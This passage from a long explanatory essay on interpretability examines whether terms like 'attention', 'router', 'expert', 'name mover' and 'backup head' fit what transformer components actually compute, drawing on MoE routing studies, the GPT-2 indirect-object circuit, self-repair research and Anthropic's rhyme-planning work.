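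Lindsay thinks attention in transformers resembles biological attention less than the earlier mechanism did. In early translation networks, the part that produced the translation used its current state to reweigh the words of the original sentence for each word of output. Lindsay finds no obvious top-down control of this kind when a transformer encodes a sentence. She suggests the closest psychological parallel is priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital". Her objection applies less exactly to a model like GPT-2, where the query comes from the position that has to predict the next token, but the point about limited resources still holds.

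Some artificial networks are closer to the psychological meaning. Lindsay describes one from 2014 that processes only a small patch of an image at a time and uses the patches it has processed so far to select the next one. The phrase "looks for an object" keeps much more of its ordinary sense when applied to this network, because the network selects places in sequence, saves computation by skipping the rest, and has to combine information from the patches it processes.

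### A channel without senders

"Channel" suits the residual stream in some respects, because blocks affect one another only through it and it does no processing of its own. The image also suggested a useful calculation, in which Elhage and colleagues multiply the output matrix of one block by the input matrix of a later one. The resulting "virtual weights" measure how strongly the later block responds to what the earlier one added. If a head adds 3 to each of two numbers in the stream, a later block that sums them gets 6 from that head, and a block that subtracts one from the other gets 0.

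They use "bandwidth" to mean the number of dimensions in the stream, which is small for what the stream has to carry. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many have yet to use it. The researchers suspected that some components free up space by adding the negative of what an earlier component wrote, and they found hints of this.

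In telecommunications, bandwidth limits how much gets through per second, but the residual stream has no such rate. It also has no point at which it is full, because directions can overlap. Crowding instead makes the contributions interfere with one another.

The words "send" and "receive" are more misleading, because a head's vector isn't directed to any particular block. Every later block multiplies the whole running total by its own matrices, and the total doesn't directly show which head contributed what. A head's contribution may influence several later blocks or none. Even "moving information" is inexact, because the original stays where it was.

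Elhage and colleagues write that layers can "send different information to different layers" by using different directions. Training can produce this, since it adjusts all the matrices together and may tune one block's output to another's input. But "send" normally implies a sender who intends a particular person to understand the message. The evidence that one block passes information specifically to another is a large virtual weight between them and an experiment in which changing the first block's output changes what the second computes. Researchers need the same kind of evidence when they name heads for a role in communication, such as "name movers" in GPT-2 or "broadcast heads" in Claude.

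### Five questions about "looks for" and "reads"

"Looks for" refers to the comparison of a query with keys. "Reads" is less definite, because each head multiplies the residual stream by three different matrices to produce queries, keys and values. "The head reads the word" could mean that the word affects the attention weights or that it affects what the head adds to the stream.

A description of an induction head's operation lets readers predict more than the phrase "looks for" does. Suppose a text mentions Maria Silva and Maria Lopez and then has "Maria" again. A person looking for the surname might notice the conflict or pick the more recent surname. With the scores in the table, the head gives each surname a weight of 0.49 and raises the score of both.

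An induction head doesn't need the ability it helps to explain, because a dot product can detect a match without recognising a word. But a head that "looks for the subject of the sentence" has keys that can mark the subject only if earlier layers have already computed which word it is. The explanation is incomplete until someone shows how those layers do this.

To find out whether the network uses what a token contains, researchers have to change the token's value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed. Deleting the token also changes the attention weights on all the other tokens, as happens when an attention sink is removed.

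The prediction borrowed from people that fails most clearly is that a high attention weight marks what matters most. The prediction that a search can find nothing holds for induction heads, but when there is no match, the head attends strongly to the first token.

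## Routers and "experts" in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual feed-forward block with several, called experts, and a small calculation called the router selects a few of them for each token. The layer saves computation by not running most of its experts, whereas an attention head saves none by giving a token little weight. *StableMoE* (2022) traces the mixture-of-experts idea to Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, and its use in large language models to Shazeer and colleagues in 2017.

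*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. The model has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token.

### How the router chooses

The router is a matrix with one list of learned weights for each expert. Multiplying a token's vector by this matrix gives one score per expert. Suppose a layer has four experts and the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The layer keeps the top two scores and applies softmax to them. Since *e*² is 7.39 and *e*¹ is 2.72, the first expert's output gets a weight of 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.731 and the second's gets 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.269. The layer runs only these two experts on the token's vector, multiplies each output by its weight, and adds the results to the residual stream.

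If x is the token's vector and W the router's matrix, Mixtral's rule for the weights is:

Softmax(TopK(x · W))

Some models apply softmax to all the scores before selecting experts. The first two experts would then get 0.609 and 0.224, but the layer would still use those two.

A small change in a score can change which experts are chosen. If the third score rose from 0.5 to 1.01, the third expert would replace the second. Each layer also has its own router and experts, so no single expert handles a whole sentence, or even a whole word. In Mixtral, which has 32 layers, one token passes through 64 of the model's 256 experts.

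The word "expert" suggests mastery of a field, such as medicine. "Router" suggests a dispatcher who understands a request and knows who can deal with it. Some writers also describe experts as having preferences. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts layers where each token goes to its highest-scoring experts with layers where the experts "select their preferred tokens". In a table of scores with a row for each token and a column for each expert, the first kind of layer takes the highest scores in each row and the second takes the highest in each column.

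### Why the load has to be balanced

Without some correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. These get more training than the others, which makes the router favour them even more. Large models also keep different experts on different chips, so one overloaded expert slows down the rest. Designers therefore often add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective:

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

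Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens an expert receives, and P is the average probability the router gives it. When all experts are used equally, the penalty is 1.

The result depends on which tokens the calculation includes. Training systems split each batch of text into small portions, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that one portion often contains text from a single subject. For example, a layer might have two experts and process two portions, one of computer code and one of prose. Each token goes to one expert, and the router gives that expert a probability of almost 1.

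| How the router divides the tokens | Penalty on the code | Penalty on the prose | Penalty on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code to one expert, all prose to the other | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Half of the code and half of the prose to each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system gives the division by subject the worst possible score if it calculates the penalty for each portion and averages the results, but does not penalize the division if it calculates over both portions together.

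Qiu and colleagues trained models both ways. When they balanced each small portion, no expert received more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics, but when they balanced the whole batch, many experts received more than 20 per cent of the tokens in mathematics. Balancing the whole batch also made the models better. With 15 billion weights, a model scored 54.3 per cent on a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 48.1 per cent when each portion was balanced. To check whether the larger number of tokens was responsible, they calculated the penalty on a random sample from the whole batch that was no bigger than one portion. This worked almost as well as using the whole batch, so the improvement came from the variety of the text.

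Other designs have no such penalty, or only a weak one. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a method that corrects the scores instead. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the system adds a correction to each expert's score before choosing, and keeps raising it for experts with too few tokens and lowering it for those with too many. In the example with four experts, suppose the second has received too many tokens and has a correction of −0.3, while the third has a correction of +0.3. Their scores become 0.7 and 0.8, so the token goes to the third. A human dispatcher might also pass a caller to someone less busy, but that choice would be based on workload rather than on what the caller needed.

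In some layers, the choice of experts doesn't depend on the context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose first few layers assign experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's number in the vocabulary. In those layers, the word "bank" gets the same experts whether the text is about rivers or loans.

### Subjects, symbols and fine-grained tasks

Jiang and colleagues checked whether Mixtral's experts specialized in particular subjects and, to their surprise, found no obvious pattern. The router distributed tokens from biology and philosophy papers among the experts in very similar proportions, and only a set of artificially generated mathematics problems differed slightly. Routing was more clearly related to the form of the text. For example, the spaces that indent computer code always went to the same experts. In a middle layer, two successive tokens had the same first-choice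 expert about a quarter of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. If the router sorted text by subject, this would probably happen more often, since the subject rarely changes from one token to the next.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar result for a model with 32 experts per layer. Routing depended almost entirely on the token itself, whatever the context, though related languages such as Japanese and Korean did favour the same expert. One expert received "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 received a lot of code and mathematics, but the label "technical expert" could mislead, because the tokens it received most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

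Later in 2024, *OLMoE* described an open model whose experts specialise by subject, and confirmed that Mixtral's hardly do. It suggests that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one block in an earlier model and stayed alike. Qiu and colleagues also partly attribute the lack of specialisation to most developers balancing their models on small portions of text.

Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about what experts do, partly because they measure different things. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the top experts for nine subject areas in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B. They divided the number of experts two subjects shared by the number on either subject's list. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, where 1 would mean identical lists. They call the shared experts a "standing committee" and write that they "simply refuse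 to specialize", though the study observed only that certain blocks had high scores in every subject.

This is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. By default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each multiple-choice question. If the questions all end with the same words, such as a request for the answer, those words may cause much of the overlap.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make the best case for specialisation. They argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. Language models labelled each expert based on the passages where it added the most to the residual stream, then scored the label by using it to tell passages where the expert was active from those where it was inactive. Features of sparse autoencoders are labelled and scored in much the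 same way. Most labels for the experts scored above 0.8 out of 1.

They also wrote sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The model consistently used each expert on the sentences written for it, and left it idle in 80 per cent of cases on sentences written for other experts. The 80 per cent figure means little by itself, because OLMoE uses only 8 of 64 experts for each token, so an expert chosen at random would be idle on any given token 87.5 per cent of the time. But the contrast between the two sets of sentences is good evidence that the labels predict something.

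Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert has many unrelated specialities. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert specialised in one subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one group. Instead, each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for 20 features chosen at random. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

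Lasy and colleagues also tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under stricter conditions, where it scored only 0.38 and 0.31 on the two models. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A judge who always answered "active" would have scored 0.67 in Herbst and colleagues' test, which used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but 0.26 in the stricter test.

These two findings are compatible. Herbst and colleagues based their labels on the passages where an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert at all. An expert could have one strong speciality and still process many other kinds of token. Other research has found experts for particular languages, or a few experts whose removal switches off a model's refusals. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that such results show that an expert takes part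 in a task, but not that it does nothing else.

The division by subject is clearer among the neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed to text on different subjects, such as medicine, code and mathematics. They kept the top 6.25 per cent for each subject. Two samples on the same subject shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 for samples on different subjects. Removing a subject's top neurons confirmed that the models relied on them.

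Most experts contain neurons for several subjects, so looking at whole experts can hide specialization by subject. The mixture is uneven, though, and experts with more than their share of a subject's neurons also receive more of its tokens. The label "medical expert" therefore usually overstates the specialization, although subjects do make a difference.

### A known rule with an unexplained origin

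Anyone with a model's weights can recompute a router's choice of experts exactly. For gpt-oss-20b, this means calculating 32 weighted sums of the numbers in the token's vector, one for each expert, and comparing the results. The calculation is easy to check, but it doesn't explain why training produced these weights or what the numbers in the vector represent.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens about different subjects go to different experts to the extent that earlier layers have given them different vectors. The router only multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. On this account, understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding the vectors, and perhaps harder, since tokens with quite different vectors can also get the same experts.

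Their experiments show that human ideas of similarity poorly predict which experts a model uses. They took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by the same language model. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to process a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed only when the model was generating its answer to the question.

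They also found that later layers of gpt-oss-20b route the same word to different experts in different contexts, contrary to what *OpenMoE* reports. They attribute the older result to insufficient training.

It isn't clear how much the router needs to learn. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), models whose routers kept their random starting weights throughout training did almost as well as models with trained routers. Models whose routers got new random weights at every step did worse. This is likely because the rest of the network can adapt to an arbitrary rule as long as the rule stays the same. The researchers also tried giving each language its own expert, which worked less well than they had expected.

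*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found a larger advantage for trained routers. The model with a frozen random router had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 35.0, compared with 32.8 for the one with a standard trained router. The trained router also had many more weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. The best trained router of a smaller design scored 33.9. These results suggest that training the router helps, but that much of the benefit of having experts doesn't depend on dividing the work well among them.

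Researchers have proposed several reasons why training groups tokens the way it does. *OpenMoE* found that routing settled very early, and suggests that once an expert has been trained on a token, sending the token to another expert would increase the error. Zhou and colleagues add that the neurons inside the experts go on changing long after the ranking of the experts looks stable. Lasy and colleagues think unrelated topics may share an expert because they rarely occur together and so interfere less. They leave open whether an expert's tokens have similar meanings or only need similar processing.

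### Five questions about "expert" and "router"

"Routes" refers to a definite operation, and when the experts are on different chips, the system literally sends the token's vector to one of them and brings the result back. An "expert" is a feed-forward block with its own weights, and the term doesn't describe what the block does.

A reader who knows the formula can predict every choice that the word "router" would help them predict, and some that the word would lead them to get wrong. The word suggests a dispatcher, who might ask a caller to repeat a meaningless request. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled the words of a text, the router's highest probabilities fell, but the layer still selected its usual number of experts.

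A router can pick experts for a request without understanding it, as the fixed formula in *DeepSeek-V4* shows. If a router separates medicine from law, it depends on earlier layers to do so, as does an attention head that finds the subject of a sentence.

A chosen expert always contributes to the calculation, but its contribution may not matter much. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. This raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but hurt its predictions far more when the text included an answer.

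The prediction that experts specialize by field failed in Mixtral and has held only partly in later models. It does hold when engineers build in the specialization. *Self-MoE* (2024) describes a system whose developers first trained separate experts for areas such as coding and general knowledge, and its router mostly sent each kind of task to the matching expert. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) borrows the distinction between human memory for facts and for skills. It found that different kinds of language test tended to activate different experts, but no expert was used for only one kind.

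## "Name movers" and "backup" heads in GPT-2

Researchers also name attention heads after their roles in a joint procedure, as if the heads were members of a team, whereas a label such as "medical expert" describes one component by itself. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes such a procedure in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The paper examines how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

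The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads in seven classes. In their account, the heads find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one left.

### How the heads produce "Mary"

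| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | A record of the previous word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | The same position, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From "to" to the second "John" | A change to the name movers' queries |
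| Name mover | 3 | From "to" to "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From "to" to "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | From "to" to one or more of the names | Varies from head to head |

The procedure starts at the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads add information about where "John" appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last word, "to", where the model predicts the next word. There the information changes the name movers' queries.

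Suppose a name mover would otherwise give all three names the same score, but the S-inhibition heads reduce its score for each "John" by 3. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out the other words.

| Word | Score without S-inhibition | Weight | Score with S-inhibition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 0.333 | 4 | 0.909 |
| First "John" | 4 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Second "John" | 4 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.045 |

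A name mover head raises each name's output score roughly in proportion to its attention weight on that name. Without the S-inhibition heads, it would raise the score more for "John", which appears twice in the prompt.

To test each link, Wang and colleagues used a form of patching that changes one head's output only along a chosen connection. They got the replacement output by running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names. When they changed what the S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries, the name movers gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

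They also separated two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads' output, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The average gap between the two names' output scores was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and T is defined the same way for the name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured gap was −3.16, so the model gave "John" a much higher score than the other name.

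In that experiment the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and other heads determine which name they attend to. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) nonetheless describes name movers as "responsible for getting the right answer".

"S-inhibition" is even easier to misread. In an account by the language model GPT-5, reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), these heads lower the output score of "John". In the account by Wang and colleagues, they mainly lower the name movers' attention to "John". Researchers can distinguish the two effects by holding the name movers' outputs fixed, because a direct reduction in the score would remain. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) phrases the main signal, a vector that makes some dot products smaller, as the order "Don't attend to the name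 in first/second position".

### What 87 per cent leaves out

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. The gap between the two names' scores was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, or 87 per cent as large.

This figure covers only the attention heads, because the researchers left the feed-forward blocks in place. When they removed all of those blocks except the first, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came about as close to the full model's score as the circuit that included them, so a close match doesn't show which heads belong in the explanation.

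A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by a similar amount. They did when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that would produce the largest difference, the circuit's score and the model's differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap between the names. These combinations mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain why they mattered.

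### From "negative name movers" to copy suppression

The two negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model "hedge", since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. That guess assigns the heads a purpose but doesn't explain what they do in other kinds of text.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general rule for one of them, head 10.7 (the seventh head in layer 10, counting from zero). It has three steps:

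1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head lowers the word's score.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers that score too, even though "Mary" is correct.

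McDougall and colleagues checked the rule against the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to the token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. They then ran the model on ordinary web text, keeping only the part of the head's effect that the rule describes. This changed the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether, so they report that the rule accounts for 76.9 per cent of the effect.

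The rule lets readers predict what the head will do in sentences without names, which the label "negative name mover" does not. It still doesn't specify when the head acts strongly or weakly. The head's purpose is less certain than the rule. Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, as the "hedge" guess would suggest. But McDougall and colleagues think this could be incidental, and that such heads may instead form to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

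### What "backup" heads respond to

Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the gap between the names' scores fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads now had a large effect on the answer, and the researchers called them "backup name movers". The name suggests a deputy who notices that a colleague is absent and takes over.

The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another even before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one responded more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers chose them by the size of their effect after the ablation, without requiring their outputs to have changed. Two of them are in layer 9, as are the earliest name movers. Heads in the same layer don't receive one another's output, so the ablation can't have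 changed what these two computed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated whole attention layers. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. This shows that compensation doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues go further and say that the result disproves the dropout explanation.

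The Hydra, a monster in Greek myth, grows new heads when someone cuts one off. McGrath and colleagues concede in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the total effect still falls. Researchers now usually call the phenomenon self-repair. They measure it by comparing the drop in the right token's score after an ablation with the ablated part's direct contribution to that score.

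One cause is copy suppression. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score of "Mary", and a later head subtracts 1 in response. Without the name mover, the later head no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the sentences about names. Some feed-forward blocks can have the same effect because they partly cancel what earlier layers added.

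Another cause is layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the model's last matrix. Roughly, it divides the vector at the final position by its length. Suppose the right token's score is the first number in the rescaled vector. If the vector is (8, 6), its length is 10 and the score is 0.8. One head contributed (5, 2), which accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8. Without that head, the vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though every other component added the same amount as before.

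Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that rescaling accounts for around 30 per cent, and advise readers to treat the figure as rough. They describe it both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the ablated head's direct effect, which are different quantities. They had first "assumed that models were intentionally self-repairing", but the rescaling result made them suspect that much of self-repair is a side effect of putting a model into a state that no input would produce.

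The backup heads that do change their output seem to respond to something the name movers add. McDougall and colleagues found that when name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to that name less. Removing the name movers removes this effect, so the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it, without any head having to detect that another is missing. It is less clear which part of the name movers' output has this effect. Taking out the direction that raises the score of "Mary", the obvious candidate, made little difference to most backup heads.

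Self-repair is also less reliable than a human deputy would be. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. For the same head, the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's score rose after the ablation. Some feed-forward neurons contributed a lot to the repair, but which ones did so varied from prompt to prompt.

They also report that on more varied text the backup heads sometimes copy names even when no name mover has been removed. The backup heads also began to copy names when given the vectors that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components can each improve the prediction of the next token as it develops, and that whichever acts first reduces what the others do. This would explain why self-repair happens without any head dedicated to it. But they note that induction and previous-token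 heads don't seem to have replacements, so the idea may apply only to some tasks.

Self-repair also makes it harder to judge how important a head is. If two heads can do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that importance then comes from how the heads interact and isn't a property of either one.

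### Is a role on one template the head's role?

The circuit discards repeated names, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John.

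The prediction succeeded, but the three-step procedure can't explain the other 77 per cent. If both names appear twice and the heads discard every repeated name, no name is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit alone on sentences like these and measured the difference between the two names' scores.

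| Times "Mary" appears | Gap in the full model | Gap in the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original sentences only "John" appears twice, so the circuit includes the connections that carry information about a repeated "John" and leaves out those that would do the same for "Mary". As a result, the circuit's S-inhibition heads always attend to "John", the wrong name, and reduce the name movers' attention to it. In the full model, one of these heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Part of the circuit's success therefore came from the researchers' choice of connections, much as the feedback for the learned gate came from someone who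 knew the rules of the 1-2-AX task.

The roles held up better than the procedure. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for the longer sentences and found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the added words.

Even within the original template, one name for a head may cover different computations. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirmed the earlier circuit but found subtle differences between sentences beginning "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary". In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups that depended on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different groups, which an average over both orders could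 hide.

### Heads with several functions

Some heads do unrelated things in different texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for examining a head across a wide range of text, and applies it to the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had identified one of the model's heads as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text. The head does attend from one line break to an earlier one, but it also attends from the end to the beginning of a long word that is split into tokens, and of a year, such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw.

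A description of one behaviour can still be wrong in its details. The head seemed to respond to all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They had not found this limit through their examples or their analysis of the features involved.

A second head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think the head more generally finds content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and helps the model repeat it. As with copy suppression, its role on the narrow task would then be one instance of a general rule. They are less sure of this rule because they can't yet state it precisely enough to test it on every example.

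Luger and colleagues' third head shows why a successful test on a template isn't enough. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, with one city that doesn't. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. But the label "odd-one-out detector" would not cover everything the head does in ordinary text, where some of its examples had nothing to do with places and others involved places from a single region. They conclude that they have found only part of what the head does.

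Some heads keep the role found on a template when tested on other text. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads in GPT-2, for example, also did what their labels suggest on random tokens, where people's names and grammar could not have helped. These labels describe a relation between positions that exists in any text, whereas "S-inhibition" refers to the subject of one kind of sentence. Labels of the first kind can reasonably be expected to apply to new text more often, but head 10.7 is the only one of these heads for which anyone has measured how much of the effect on ordinary text a single rule explains.

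### Role names as hypotheses

Role names have been useful partly because they were specific enough to be proved wrong. "Name mover" implies that a head should copy any name it attends to. Wang and colleagues tested this by calculating what each head would add to the output if it gave all its attention weight to a single name. For each of the three name movers, that name ranked among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. "Backup" implied that a head would be idle until an ablation, which led researchers to check and find that it was already active beforehand.

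The names also let researchers refer to a long series of experiments in two words. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which studies whether circuits explain models' mistakes, still uses the 2022 circuit as a reference. The names are less exact than a list of matrices, but few people could suggest the next experiment from such a list.

*Attention Head Labels*, a page of online notes, calls such names "hypotheses about computations, not stable ontological kinds". This is a good way to treat them as long as the hypothesis specifies the conditions under which it was tested. Experiments support the claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to in these sentences, but calling it "a name mover" can suggest that someone has also checked the rest of the head's behaviour.

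### Five questions about "name mover" and "backup"

"Moves" refers to a specific operation, in which a head's value and output matrices turn the vector for a name into a higher score for that name. "Backup" describes only a result, that a head had a large effect on the answer after an ablation, and at least three different calculations can produce it.

Describing the negative heads by a rule instead of a role name adds predictions. Replacing the name "backup" removes the false prediction that the head will do nothing until another head fails.

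A name mover needs no information about who received the drink, because earlier heads determine where it attends. Those heads don't need that information either, since they only have to detect that a name appeared before and where. This explanation is incomplete because the model fails without its feed-forward blocks, and Wang and colleagues didn't establish what those blocks contribute.

Experiments with reversed signals show that the model uses the information these heads carry. It relies on the position of the first "John" more than on the name. "Position" here seems to mean the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because moving both further into the text made no difference.

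Self-repair is usually partial and varies from token to token, whereas a deputy would be expected to do the whole job whenever a colleague was away. The title of *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a study of the same circuit, borrows a neuroscience term for lasting changes in a brain, including those that help a patient recover from an injury. The comparison with brains also fails, because self-repair after an ablation makes no lasting change to the model. The weights stay the same, and the compensation happens the first time the model runs without the head and leaves no trace once the researchers put the head back.

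## The claim that Claude plans its rhymes, and the objection to mental verbs

The claim that Claude plans its rhymes is about a whole model, whereas "name mover" describes a single attention head, and planning is a much richer act than copying a name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) makes the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

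A program that produces one token at a time could write a line that rhymes with "grab it" in two ways. It could write most of the line without regard to the ending, and find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Or something it computed earlier could favour a particular ending and influence the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find the first method.

The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced which features raised the activation of others and which raised the score of "rabbit". The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, showed that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

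The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the ending. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had also promoted features that usually come before phrases like "like a". In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from a different poem, trying this at each token in turn. The last word was affected only when they intervened at the line break.

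They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the lines they present as a success ends with "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

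Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They don't know whether the transcoder missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it had worked, which they call existence proofs. "Claude sometimes plans its rhymes" would therefore be a fairer summary than "Claude plans its rhymes".

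Anthropic publicly described the method as a kind of "AI microscope" inspired by neuroscience. But the method uses a transcoder, a second network that imperfectly imitates the one being studied, whereas a microscope shows the specimen itself. The interventions are therefore better evidence than the graph, but nobody outside the company can repeat them on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are secret.

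### A definition that a small program can meet

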